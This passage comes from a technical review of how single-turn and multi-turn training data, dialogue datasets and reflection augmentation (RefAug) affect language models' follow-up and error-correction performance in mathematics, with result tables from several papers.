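| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 0.64 | 51.2 | 3.50 | 4.44 |
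| Mistral, mathematics | 70.2 | 32.3 | 24.6 | 0.46 | 70.2 | 2.18 | 3.54 |
| + general instructions | 70.7 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 0.57 | 69.5 | 2.34 | 4.08 |
| + general instructions and dialogues | 71.8 | 39.2 | 27.4 | 0.55 | 69.2 | 2.31 | 4.39 |
| + mathematical dialogues | 71.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 0.58 | 68.0 | 3.40 | 4.70 |
| Gemma-it | 37.6 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 0.47 | 46.2 | 3.07 | 3.09 |
| Gemma, mathematics | 70.7 | 29.7 | 19.9 | 0.42 | 62.7 | 1.69 | 3.24 |
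| + general instructions | 72.0 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 0.60 | 62.6 | 1.76 | 3.34 |
| + general instructions and dialogues | 74.7 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 0.62 | 63.9 | 2.05 | 3.64 |
| + mathematical dialogues | 72.1 | 47.1 | 32.6 | 0.65 | 61.9 | 3.43 | 3.77 |

The paper is unclear about which models training started from. Its main text describes specialising Mistral-Instruct, while its appendix names plain Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. If the appendix is right, the first row for each model shows a differently tuned version rather than the model before training. This does not affect comparisons among the four retrained versions.

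Training on mathematical data alone made both models more accurate in every round. Mistral trained on this data had a second-round accuracy of 32.3%, compared with 20.4% for Mistral-Instruct, and corrected 70.2% of the mistakes it was given, compared with 51.2%. But its accuracy fell by a larger proportion after the first round. The ratio of second-round to first-round accuracy was 0.46, compared with 0.64 for Mistral-Instruct, and the third-round ratio was 0.35, compared with 0.43. Gemma's second-round ratio was also lower than Gemma-it's, but their third-round ratios were both 0.28.

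The gain in error correction may have little to do with an ability to fix mistakes. Mistral solved 70.2% of the problems both when first given them and after a wrong solution and a complaint. A model that ignores the wrong attempt and starts again would be expected to score this way, and models trained only on problem-solving data tended to do that. Gemma did worse after the complaint than before it, so the wrong solution apparently still misled it at times.

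Instruction-following suffered most in error analysis, where Mistral scored 2.18 against Mistral-Instruct's 3.50, and Gemma scored 1.69 against 3.07. When the user submitted a wrong solution, the models without mathematical dialogue training typically called it correct and stopped.

General instructions recovered much of the accuracy lost in the second round but almost none of that lost in error analysis. They raised second-round accuracy by 8.3 points for Mistral and 13.7 for Gemma, but first-round accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.3 points. Adding 50,000 general conversations then lowered Mistral's second-round score by 1.4 points and raised Gemma's by 3.0. With 1,319 test problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so Mistral's drop may be noise and Gemma's gain is modest.

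The variety of the added datasets explains the benefit better than their longer contexts do. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from these longer contexts to reason about the history of a dialogue. That could explain a benefit from conversations, but most of the benefit came from single exchanges, which have no history. A model that has seen only mathematical problems may treat whatever it receives as a mathematical problem, and 53,000 requests to do other things could weaken that tendency.

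Mathematical dialogues improved error analysis, while general conversations with as many turns helped little. The mathematical dialogues raised Mistral's grade for following the instruction from 2.18 to 3.40 and its grade for diagnosing the error from 1.60 to 2.89, and Gemma improved even more. In the second round, the mathematical dialogues had a lead of only 0.4 points over general instructions for Mistral and 0.7 points over general instructions and dialogues for Gemma.

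The variety of instructions and the number of turns are therefore separate causes, although a conversation usually supplies both. Variety seems to account for most of the improvement on follow-up questions. Error analysis improved when the model saw mathematics in exchanges where the user wanted something other than a solution; general variety and extra turns were not enough. Liang and colleagues did not try single-turn requests to diagnose an error, so the dialogue form may have been unnecessary.

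The grades may also overstate the benefit of the new dataset. GPT-4 wrote part of it, wrote the wrong solutions in the test and graded the answers, and a model trained on GPT-4's conversations may write in a style that GPT-4 grades highly. The accuracy scores don't have this problem. The mathematical dialogues slightly lowered one of them, Mistral's error-correction score, from 70.2% to 68.0%. Liang and colleagues found that the retrained model tried to improve the earlier attempt, whereas its predecessor would have written a new solution. They suspect that it learned some bad corrections from faulty dialogues that nobody had filtered out. The retrained model may therefore behave more as the user asked, despite its lower score.

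### Ten thousand synthetic conversations

Graf and colleagues started from a version of Olmo 3 7B that had completed ordinary SFT, most of it on single-turn data. They took real user prompts from that data and had GPT-4.1 write other messages the same user might have sent. Some are paraphrases, as if the user were dissatisfied and asking again, and others are questions on a related topic. The method, TurnWiseData, places these messages before the original prompt, which becomes the last of two to eight user turns. GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3 32B writes the assistant's replies.

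GPT-4.1 generates each user message independently, so the user never reacts to the assistant's replies. This keeps the method cheap and stops conversations from drifting. For comparison, Graf and colleagues also made conversations by self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and amends its request, asks for clarification or builds on the last reply.

The next table shows the results of training Olmo further. The first three score columns measure the same win rates as the earlier comparison of finished models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. "Mixed" means TurnWiseData and self-talk together.

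| Training | Against GPT-4, in conversation | Against GPT-4, request alone | Against itself | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 TurnWiseData | 24.1 | 25.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 mixed | 20.7 | 25.6 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 10,000 mixed, cut to two exchanges | 20.7 | 22.7 | 43.5 | 76.3 | 62.2 |
| + 10,000 mixed, cut to one exchange | 16.9 | 25.5 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
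| Preference tuning, no added conversations | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 TurnWiseData | 39.1 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 20,000 mixed | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 mixed | 38.7 | 44.9 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 10,000 mixed, cut to one exchange | 38.6 | 50.1 | 38.9 | 83.4 | 68.0 |

Retraining with ten thousand TurnWiseData conversations raised the model's self-comparison score from 30.1 to 42.9. Its win rate against GPT-4 more than doubled in conversations but hardly changed on single requests. Graf and colleagues found gains at every conversation length they tested. The gains persisted when a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, supplied the earlier replies in the test, so the trained model wasn't merely copying good answers from its context.

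But much of this improvement did not require conversations. With the mixed data cut to a single exchange, the self-comparison still reached 40.2, against 41.9 for the full conversations. Graf and colleagues correctly conclude that single-turn data can't account for all the improvement, but on this measure about six-sevenths of the gain came from extra chat data of any length.

Extra turns account for more of the improvement in the comparison with GPT-4. Before the added training, Olmo's win rate in conversation was 13.9 points below its win rate on single requests. The one-exchange data narrowed this gap to 8.6 points and the two-exchange data to 2.0, although the second figure partly reflects a slightly lower score on single requests. Longer conversations did not narrow the gap further. If this measure is reliable, one follow-up exchange per example provides most of the benefit of training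 on conversations. Shortening the conversations also removes text, so some of the difference between one exchange and two may come from the amount of training data.

The test probably favours TurnWiseData, because Graf and colleagues built the test conversations in much the same way as the training data. This may be why TurnWiseData did slightly better than the mixture with self-talk, even though the simulated users in self-talk respond to what they read. A test with users who object or change their minds might rank the two differently.

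Fine-tuning on TurnWiseData lowered the model's score by 4.6 points on IFEval and 5.3 on MMLU. The extra turns can't be the cause, because the scores fell further, by 8.3 and 7.0 points, when the mixed data was cut to one exchange. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT makes a model depend heavily on the quality of the replies it imitates. They recommend using a stronger model to write the replies, or using preference tuning.

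Preference tuning trains a model on two replies to each prompt, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Here a strong model wrote the better reply and a weak model wrote the worse one. Adding 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations at this stage raised the self-comparison from 35.0 to 41.2 and lowered the IFEval score by about one point, without lowering the MMLU score. Adding 20,000 mixed conversations raised the self-comparison to 44.2 without lowering either score. The training method may not be the only reason for these results. Graf and colleagues mixed the new conversations into Olmo's full set of preference data, where they could make up less than 5% of the total, whereas in the SFT runs they continued training a finished checkpoint on the additional data.

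Single-turn preference data raised the model's win rate by 7.3 points on single requests but by only 1.2 points in conversation. Its win rate in conversation had been 5.4 points lower than on single requests, and the gap grew to 11.5 points.

### When training on conversations makes them worse

Multi-turn data can also lower multi-turn scores. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied tool-calling, in which a model completes a task by issuing commands to other software, in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on about 700 single-turn examples and another on about 700 multi-turn examples. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a standard test of tool-calling, the original model scored 22.7, the copy trained on single turns scored 20.2, and the copy trained on multiple turns scored 15.9. Single-turn scores stayed about the same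 or rose slightly with both kinds of data.

Liu and colleagues think the multi-turn examples gave a noisy training signal, because mistakes and ambiguities accumulate over several steps and an early command labelled as correct may cause problems later. They also measured how similar each training set was to the test data. The single-turn and multi-turn sets were both very different from it, and to the same degree, so this difference can't explain why the multi-turn set did more harm.

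The experiment is not tightly controlled, because the two copies differ in filtering and reward as well as turns, and each comes from a single training run. Liu and colleagues removed single-turn examples that the model already solved every time, but left the multi-turn examples unfiltered. They trained both copies with RL rather than SFT, and rewarded single-turn answers only for the right command in a particular output format, but multi-turn answers for the right command alone. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt, with no training, raised the multi-turn score from 22.7 to 37.2, a gain more than twice as large as the drop caused by the multi-turn data. When the team later trained on 2,600 multi-turn examples that were more carefully filtered and closer to the test, the score rose slightly further, to 39.4.

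Dialogue data of uneven quality can do similar harm in ordinary chat. In *ReSURE*, Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separately on six public collections of conversations. Four of the six lowered the model's scores on both MT-Bench and an extended version of the test. ShareGPT lowered the MT-Bench score most, from 7.13 to 6.08. All six collections lowered performance even on unseen conversations from the same collection, though in one case by only 0.01.

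The effect of adding conversations probably depends on the starting model. LLaMA had no instruction tuning before LIMA, and Olmo's instruction tuning had been mostly single-turn, so both had a lot to gain from conversations. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was already a capable chat model, and imitating older and sometimes careless conversations could easily make it worse.

Du and colleagues propose to reduce the influence of unreliable examples during training. Their method, ReSURE, groups conversations by their number of turns and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss in each group. If a conversation's loss l exceeds the threshold τ = μ + σ, ReSURE multiplies it by

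w = exp(−(l − τ) / τ)

subject to a minimum weight. With a threshold of 2, for example, a conversation with a loss of 3 receives a weight of about 0.61. The grouping matters because later turns are often harder to predict, and a single threshold would penalise long conversations for being long. Li and colleagues class this kind of work as a complement to writing more realistic dialogues, since it changes how the model learns from the data and not the data themselves.

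With ReSURE, all six collections raised the model's scores on both versions of MT-Bench, though the weighting may explain only part of the improvement. On ChatAlpaca, one of the better collections, ordinary fine-tuning gave 5.99 on the extended test and ReSURE gave 6.76. When Du and colleagues switched off only the weighting, the score was still 6.70. Some other difference in the set-up must explain most of the gap, perhaps the 640 high-quality conversations with which ReSURE begins training. A simpler remedy, removing the quarter of examples that a separate scoring model rated lowest, raised the ordinary fine-tuning score to 6.68, slightly above the 6.64 that the model had scored before any of this training.

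Du and colleagues also added GSM8K's single-round maths problems to ChatAlpaca's conversations. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model then did worse in conversation than with ChatAlpaca alone, which they attribute to overfitting to arithmetic patterns. Single-round mathematical data can therefore weaken conversation even when the training set also contains plenty of dialogue. Training with ReSURE avoided this loss, and accuracy on GSM8K was 78.3%, up from 77.7%.

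In mathematics, too, the choice of dialogues makes a large difference. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of conversations, for the same number of steps each: MathChat-sync, the existing TutorChat set, and a mix of 150,000 new tutoring dialogues (KMP-Pile) and 208,000 general conversations. The table compares the resulting models with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the developer's own tuned version. Follow-up accuracy is for the last of three rounds, and the error-finding score measures how well a model identifies the first wrong step in a pupil's solution.

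| Training data | Follow-up accuracy | Error finding | Error correction | Writing similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tuning | 76.1 | 44.1 | 52.3 | 52.8 |
| MathChat-sync | 53.5 | 9.8 | 18.9 | 71.3 |
| TutorChat | 57.7 | 38.0 | 48.5 | 69.5 |
| KMP-Pile and general conversations | 77.5 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.2 |

All three sets of dialogues made the model better at writing problems than the developer's version, but only the last also matched it on follow-up questions. MathChat-sync, which had restored error analysis in Liang and colleagues' experiment, gave the worst results at finding errors here. The tasks differ slightly, because Liang and colleagues asked for a free-text explanation, while here the model must judge whether a solution is correct and name the first faulty step. A model can learn to discuss mistakes in one format and still fail when asked in another.

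KMP-Pile had two advantages over the other two datasets. Shi and colleagues built it with nearly the same procedure as the test, and they mixed it with 208,000 general conversations that the others lacked. They did not train a model on KMP-Pile alone, so its lead may come as much from those conversations as from the quality of the tutoring.

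## Retraining with extra questions, extra answers or reflections

Developers can also enlarge a mathematical dataset in the single-round format by adding new questions, new solutions to the old questions, or more text after each solution. If any of these additions also improved answers to follow-up questions, developers could prepare a model for conversation without writing dialogue.

### More problems of the same kind

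In *MuggleMath*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model gains from extra questions and answers. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite the GSM8K training problems in five ways: changing the numbers, introducing fractions or percentages, combining concepts, adding a condition, or making the problem more complex. GPT-4 wrote most of the solutions.

On GSM8K's own test, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of questions. For LLaMA-2 7B, the fitted line was

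y = 9.8 ln x + 21.3

where y is accuracy in per cent and x is the number of training questions in thousands. Each doubling therefore adds 9.8 × ln 2, or 6.8 points, which is about what doubling the number of human-written problems would add. The line predicted 67.0% for 104,000 questions, and the model scored 66.7%. Extra answers ran out sooner. Both 7B models stopped improving once they had three solutions per new question.

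These gains hardly carried over to the competition problems in MATH. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B on GSM8K and then on MATH, it solved 9.4% of 500 MATH test problems. It scored the same when they used more than 150,000 GSM8K-style examples in the first stage, although training on that larger set alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 50.0% to 74.0%. The smaller LLaMA-2 7B improved from 6.0% to 8.4% on MATH, a difference of only 12 problems. In a plot of LLaMA-2 7B's internal representations of the questions, the rewritten problems fell in the same region as the originals, while most of MATH lay elsewhere. The researchers recommend starting from questions on more varied subjects.

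Extra solutions can help with unfamiliar cases if the task stays the same. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 1,000 maps for a simple planning task. Providing several correct solutions per map, rather than one, improved accuracy in almost all cases, especially on maps unlike those in training, such as larger ones. But moving to a larger map is a smaller change than moving from grade-school arithmetic to competition algebra.

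Moving to a new subject also differs from continuing a conversation. Testing whether extra data helps a model continue a conversation requires asking the retrained model a second question, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2024 for RefAug, which adds a reflection after each answer.

### What a reflection contains

RefAug keeps the number of training problems the same but makes each example longer by adding a two-part reflection. *Alternative reasoning* solves the same problem another way. *Follow-up reasoning* either restates the problem in general form, which Zhang and colleagues call abstraction, or applies the method to a harder problem, which they call analogy. GPT-4-turbo writes both parts from the problem and its existing solution, and it chooses between abstraction and analogy.

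One of the two examples the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo as a guide starts from the equation (x − 99)(x − 101) = 8. The original solution substitutes t = x − 100, which gives (t − 1)(t + 1) = 8. Then t² = 9, so t is 3 or −3, and x is 103 or 97.

The alternative reasoning substitutes t = x − 99. The equation becomes t(t − 2) = 8, which factorises as (t − 4)(t + 2) = 0 and gives the same two values of x. The text also explains that both substitutions work because 99 and 101 are so close together that subtracting a number near them leaves only small constants.

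The follow-up is an analogy, x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) = 360. Multiplying the outer two factors gives x² + 3x, and multiplying the inner two gives x² + 3x + 2. With t = x² + 3x, the equation becomes t(t + 2) = 360, so t is 18 or −20. Taking t = 18 gives x = 3 or x = −6, and t = −20 gives no real solution.

The loss covers both the answer and the reflection. RefAug lengthens the average training sequence from 171 tokens to 892, but replies stay short, growing only from 186 tokens to 219, because generation stops before the reflection.

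The annotations are not always correct. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 reflective sections by hand. For GSM8K problems, 96% of the alternative solutions and 96% of the follow-ups were free of errors, but for MATH only 76% and 72% were. They trained on the data without filtering it, partly because a faulty solution often contains many correct steps. Li and colleagues had already found that filtering GPT-4's answers by majority vote generally lowered accuracy for a given amount of data.

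### Follow-up questions and corrections after retraining

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the roughly 15,000 training problems of GSM8K and MATH, with various additions. In the table below, "extra questions" adds one new problem and solution for each original problem, and "extra answers" adds one new solution. GPT-4-turbo wrote both. "MetaMath" is a sample of 40,000 examples from the dataset by Yu and colleagues. That dataset also contains backward questions, where the model receives the answer and must find a number missing from the problem. "Doubled" means a second set of the same kind of data was added.

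The first six score columns come from MathChat's follow-up and error-correction tasks. The last two give the share of 273 MINT mathematics problems that the model solved on its first attempt and within five attempts, with GPT-4 commenting after each failed one.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 2 ÷ round 1 | Round 3 ÷ round 1 | Error correction | MINT, 1 attempt | MINT, 5 attempts |
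|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.3 | 25.7 | 15.3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 50.7 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| Standard + RefAug | 60.1 | 35.4 | 27.5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 73.0 | 22.3 | 39.6 |
| Extra questions | 56.0 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 65.5 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| Extra questions, doubled | 59.1 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 63.5 | 27.1 | 37.7 |
| Extra questions + RefAug | 63.0 | 42.2 | 34.4 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 76.5 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
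| Extra answers | 66.2 | 34.3 | 23.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 72.1 | 23.1 | 35.5 |
| Extra answers, doubled | 67.9 | 36.6 | 28.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 71.9 | 25.6 | 34.8 |
| Extra answers + RefAug | 72.9 | 44.9 | 36.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 80.2 | 28.9 | 48.0 |
| MetaMath | 68.5 | 37.5 | 24.9 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 61.2 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| MetaMath, doubled | 69.3 | 38.9 | 26.1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 60.1 | 21.6 | 27.8 |
| MetaMath + RefAug | 73.8 | 43.9 | 35.0 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 79.5 | 27.5 | 41.0 |

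Adding RefAug to the standard data raised first-round accuracy by 3.8 points and third-round accuracy by 12.3. Third-round accuracy therefore rose from 27% to 46% of first-round accuracy. For Gemma 7B, it also rose, from 34% to 51%.

Extra questions and answers also helped in later rounds. MetaMath gave higher second-round accuracy than RefAug alone (37.5% against 35.4%), although its ratio was lower because it started from a much higher first-round score. RefAug was ahead by the third round. Extra questions didn't change first-round accuracy but raised third-round accuracy from 15.3% to 21.0%, so even single-round data can improve accuracy in later rounds.

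In Zhang and colleagues' own results, extra questions, extra answers and MetaMath raised Mistral's error correction score from 50.7% to 65.5%, 72.1% and 61.2% respectively, although they write that all three hurt its performance on this task. Doubling the added data lowered each of Mistral's improved scores by 2 points or less. For Gemma, doubling the extra questions raised the score from 67.7% to 70.4%, and doubling the extra answers raised it from 74.0% to 77.4%.

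First-round accuracy is a useful baseline for error correction, since a model can ignore the wrong solution and solve the problem afresh. After a wrong solution and a complaint, Mistral trained on standard data scored 5.6 points below its first-round accuracy. With MetaMath it scored 7.3 points below, but with RefAug it scored 12.9 points above. Something in the conversation must have helped the RefAug model, perhaps the usable parts of the wrong solution or the signal to try another method.

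The MINT results also suggest that RefAug teaches a model to make better use of a second attempt. After one failed attempt and a comment from GPT-4, the RefAug model's success rate rose from 22.3% to 33.7%, while the standard model's rose from 20.9% to 24.9%. Three further attempts added only 5.9 points to the RefAug model's score. With 273 problems, each score has a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points, but the 7.4-point difference between the two models' gains on the second attempt is large enough to take seriously.

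Reflections also improved single-round accuracy, from an average of 40.2% to 47.0% over seven tests. Extra answers did slightly better on that average, at 47.9%. But on the mathematical part of MMLU, whose subjects go well beyond grade school, extra questions and extra answers made almost no difference (38.2% and 37.8%, against 37.7% for standard data), while reflections raised accuracy to 43.6%. This fits the finding in *MuggleMath* that training on more problems of a familiar kind does little to improve accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics.

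Mistral with extra answers and RefAug was trained on about 30,000 examples, none of them dialogues. It outperformed the Mistral that Liang and colleagues had retrained with mathematical dialogues by 3.9 points in the second round, 8.2 in the third and 12.2 on error correction. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different problems and solutions. Zhang and colleagues also left out MathChat's two open-ended tasks, error analysis and problem writing, where mathematical fine-tuning had done the most damage and training on dialogues had helped most. A model trained with RefAug might still solve the problem when asked to diagnose an error.

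### Moving the reflection and changing its author

Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments on Mistral. They put each reflection before the answer in one, and used reflections written by LLaMA-3-70B instead of GPT-4-turbo in the other.

| Training data | Average of seven single-round tests | Round 2 | Round 3 | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra answers | 47.9 | 34.3 | 23.6 | 72.1 |
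| + reflection before the answer | 55.3 | 31.0 | 20.6 | 68.3 |
| + reflection after the answer | 56.8 | 44.9 | 36.2 | 80.2 |
| Standard | 40.2 | 25.7 | 15.3 | 50.7 |
| + reflections by GPT-4-turbo | 47.0 | 35.4 | 27.5 | 73.0 |
| + reflections by LLaMA-3-70B | 46.1 | 32.6 | 23.9 | 50.0 |

The position of the reflection barely affected results on single-round tests but made a large difference in conversation. When the reflection came first, the model did worse on follow-up questions than it had with no reflections.

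Part of this loss may come from the test rather than from what the model learned. A model trained to reflect first writes a reflection before every answer, and its replies averaged 981 tokens, so by the third round its context held two long reflections as well as the questions and answers. The researchers could have ruled out this explanation by deleting the reflections from the history. But a long history can't explain the drop in error correction, because the conversation in that task contains only the problem, a supplied wrong solution and the complaint. The order of the training text must therefore matter at least for that task.

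When LLaMA-3-70B wrote the reflections instead of GPT-4-turbo, about 70% of the improvement on follow-up questions remained, but none of the improvement on error correction did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflective reasoning needs better data than single-round answering does, but they do not report how many of LLaMA's reflections were wrong or what they lacked. GPT-4 also wrote MathChat's wrong solutions, so training on GPT-4-turbo's text may simply have made the model more familiar with the style of those solutions.

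Chance is another possible explanation. GPT-4-turbo wrote the reflections three times, and the models trained on each batch had single-round averages between 46.4% and 47.0%. The researchers give no conversation scores for the repeats, so it is hard to say how much the error-correction score would vary between runs.

### Understanding, length, author or format

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefits of RefAug to a deeper understanding of each problem. To support this, they had GPT-4 classify the model's mistakes on GSM8K. With RefAug, the number of solutions with faulty reasoning fell from 424 to 374, and the number with faulty calculation fell from 287 to 264. The drop in reasoning errors is consistent with their explanation, but almost any effective training would also reduce such errors.

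RefAug gives the model about five times as much text to learn from, but the extra text alone doesn't explain why it helps in conversation. Placing the reflection before the answer uses nearly the same amount of text and does not help there.

Another comparison, with training data of nearly equal length, is less favourable to RefAug. A GPT-4-turbo solution averages 358 tokens in the training data, so the doubled set of extra answers contains about 171 + 2 × 358 = 887 tokens per problem, against RefAug's 892. At this length, the two kinds of data gave Mistral nearly the same absolute scores in conversation. With extra answers it scored 36.6% and 28.0% in the later rounds and 71.9% on error correction, against 35.4%, 27.5% and 73.0% with RefAug. Gemma's scores were also close, apart from a lead of 2.4 points for extra answers in the second round. RefAug was clearly better in the later-round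 ratio and in the use of feedback on MINT, where the gain over five attempts was 17.2 points, against 9.2 with extra answers.

Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the main solutions in the two sets differ in quality. Replacing the original GSM8K and MATH solutions with GPT-4-turbo's was enough alone to raise Mistral's single-round average from 40.2% to 49.2%, and RefAug on its own keeps the originals. Adding reflections to GPT-4-turbo's solutions raised the average further, to 54.8%, but the comparison data was not lengthened to match.

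The strength of the annotator is another possible explanation for the gains, and the switch to LLaMA-3-70B tests it most directly. Annotator strength may account for the entire gain in error correction, but it accounts for less than a third of the gain on follow-up questions. A strong annotator also doesn't guarantee an improvement, since GPT-4-turbo wrote the reflections that did harm when they came before the answer.

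A third possible explanation is that reflections resemble the test tasks. In an analogy, the model meets a new problem just after solving a related one, as in MathChat's follow-up rounds. In an alternative solution, it makes a second attempt with the first in view, which is close to what error correction and MINT require. On this account, RefAug is a kind of dialogue in which the model, rather than a user, writes the next question. This would also explain why reflections placed before the answer do harm, since the model then never practises continuing from a finished answer.

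One could test this by training on one part of the reflection at a time and measuring performance in conversation. Follow-up reasoning alone should then help mainly with later questions, and alternative reasoning alone mainly with corrections. Zhang and colleagues trained models on each part alone but did not report how these models performed in conversation. The single-round averages were 44.2% with follow-up reasoning, 45.1% with alternative reasoning and 47.0% with both.

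The improvement on follow-up questions probably comes mainly from practice at continuing from an answer, since this explains the effect of order without assuming anything about understanding. If so, RefAug is still just as useful to a developer.

### Later tests on other models

Three later papers retrained models with RefAug to compare it with new methods, and only *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them in conversation. *LEMMA* is mainly about training on mistakes, but it also ran MathChat's tasks on LLaMA-3 8B models trained with several kinds of single-round data. Its RefAug data includes extra solutions by GPT-4-turbo, and GPT-4o wrote all of the enlarged version.

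| Training data | Examples | GSM8K test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15,000 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 37.2 | 28.3 | 66.1 |
| MetaMath | 395,000 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 40.1 | 66.6 |
| Answers by GPT-4o | 89,000 | 72.1 | 78.8 | 45.6 | 37.9 | 80.0 |
| RefAug | 30,000 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 36.5 | 82.7 |
| RefAug, enlarged | 90,000 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 47.0 | 38.6 | 83.8 |

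RefAug again did much better than the standard data, by 8.2 points in the third round and 16.6 on error correction. But training on large sets of ordinary answers worked slightly better than RefAug for follow-up questions, and training on GPT-4o's answers came within 3 points of it on error correction. Tripling the RefAug data added only about 2 points in the later rounds and 1 on error correction.

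MetaMath greatly improved performance on follow-up questions but barely improved error correction. LLaMA-3-70B's reflections had shown the same pattern for Mistral, to a lesser degree. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated MetaMath's solutions, so both results could mean that error correction depends on training data from a strong model. However, DART-Math, a single-round dataset with solutions from an open 7-billion-parameter model, reached 80.6% in the same experiment.

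The results don't show whether reflections reduce the relative loss between rounds. The first-round questions are the GSM8K test questions, but Pan and colleagues report two different accuracies on them for each model, presumably because the prompts or scoring differed. With the MathChat figures, the third-round ratio is 0.53 for RefAug and 0.48 for GPT-4o's answers. With the GSM8K figures, the two ratios are reversed.

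The other two papers report only single-round tests, where the benefit of RefAug was less consistent. In *MetaLadder*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data), whereas Zhang and colleagues had trained for three. With RefAug, average accuracy over six tests fell from 36.1% to 35.6% for LLaMA-3 8B and rose from 47.3% to 49.2% for DeepSeekMath 7B. Both models scored 1.3 to 2.4 points higher on GSM8K and MATH when the reflection came before the answer. A developer who relied on those tests would choose the arrangement that had made Mistral worse at follow-up questions.

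*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, November 2026) contains the most recent comparison. Over five tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.5% with RefAug and 72.8% with a larger set of GPT-written answers, but DeepSeek-Math 7B averaged 71.9% with RefAug and 75.5% with the larger set. The evidence that reflections help in conversation therefore still comes from Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, all released in 2023 or 2024.

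Other researchers have since developed the idea of training on text that the model never writes in use. In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models* (2025), the training text continues past the end of the answer with the model's evaluation of its own work and a predicted reward. As in RefAug, generation stops before this part, so the evaluation adds no computation when the model is used. Wrong answers can also be training examples, provided that the model marks them as wrong in its evaluation.

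## Experiments on puzzles and synthetic arithmetic

Adding reflections, extra solutions or dialogues to a training set changes several things at once. Puzzles and synthetic arithmetic let researchers change them one at a time. A program can generate any number of problems, solve them, insert an error at a chosen step, and check every line of a model's reply, not just the final answer. Researchers can also rewrite one sentence of the instructions without changing the rest of the task.

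These experiments test whether a model can follow an instruction that differs from the one in training and whether it can recover from a mistake already in the text. Conversation requires both of these narrower abilities, but no user asks a follow-up question in any of the experiments.

### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a game in which the player combines the values of four cards, using each exactly once, to make 24. The training prompts gave the jack, queen and king a value of 10, while the test prompts gave them values of 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, for example, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 solves the training version and (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 solves the test version. A second task was to follow written directions through city streets. The training prompts asked for compass directions such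 as "north", and the test prompts asked for relative ones such as "slightly left".

Chu and colleagues first used SFT to teach the model the output format, then continued training from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. In the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with SFT. In text navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. The pattern was the same in versions of both tasks that used images. Random guessing would probably score above 1.3%, so the model may have been answering in a form that was invalid under the new rules.

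The training format also differed from the test format. Each SFT example paired one prompt with one ideal response, while the card-game test allowed up to five attempts, and an automatic checker returned a message after each failure. Chu and colleagues therefore ran SFT again on card-game examples whose prompts contained earlier errors and the checker's messages. Success under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself, not the data, caused the drop.

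That conclusion goes too far, because the face cards still had the same value in all the new examples. The experiment does show that putting failed attempts in the context isn't enough to make a model follow a changed rule. This fits the results of retraining on MathChat's tasks, where the variety of instructions and the number of turns had separate effects.

RL also generalised better when the format allowed more attempts per problem. For the same amount of computation, it improved success under the new rule by 0.5 points with one attempt, 2.2 with three, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. When RL started from a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule.

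### Renamed moves in Sokoban

The new card rule also introduces numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) separated the change in rule from the change in numbers. They repeated the card game with other values and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

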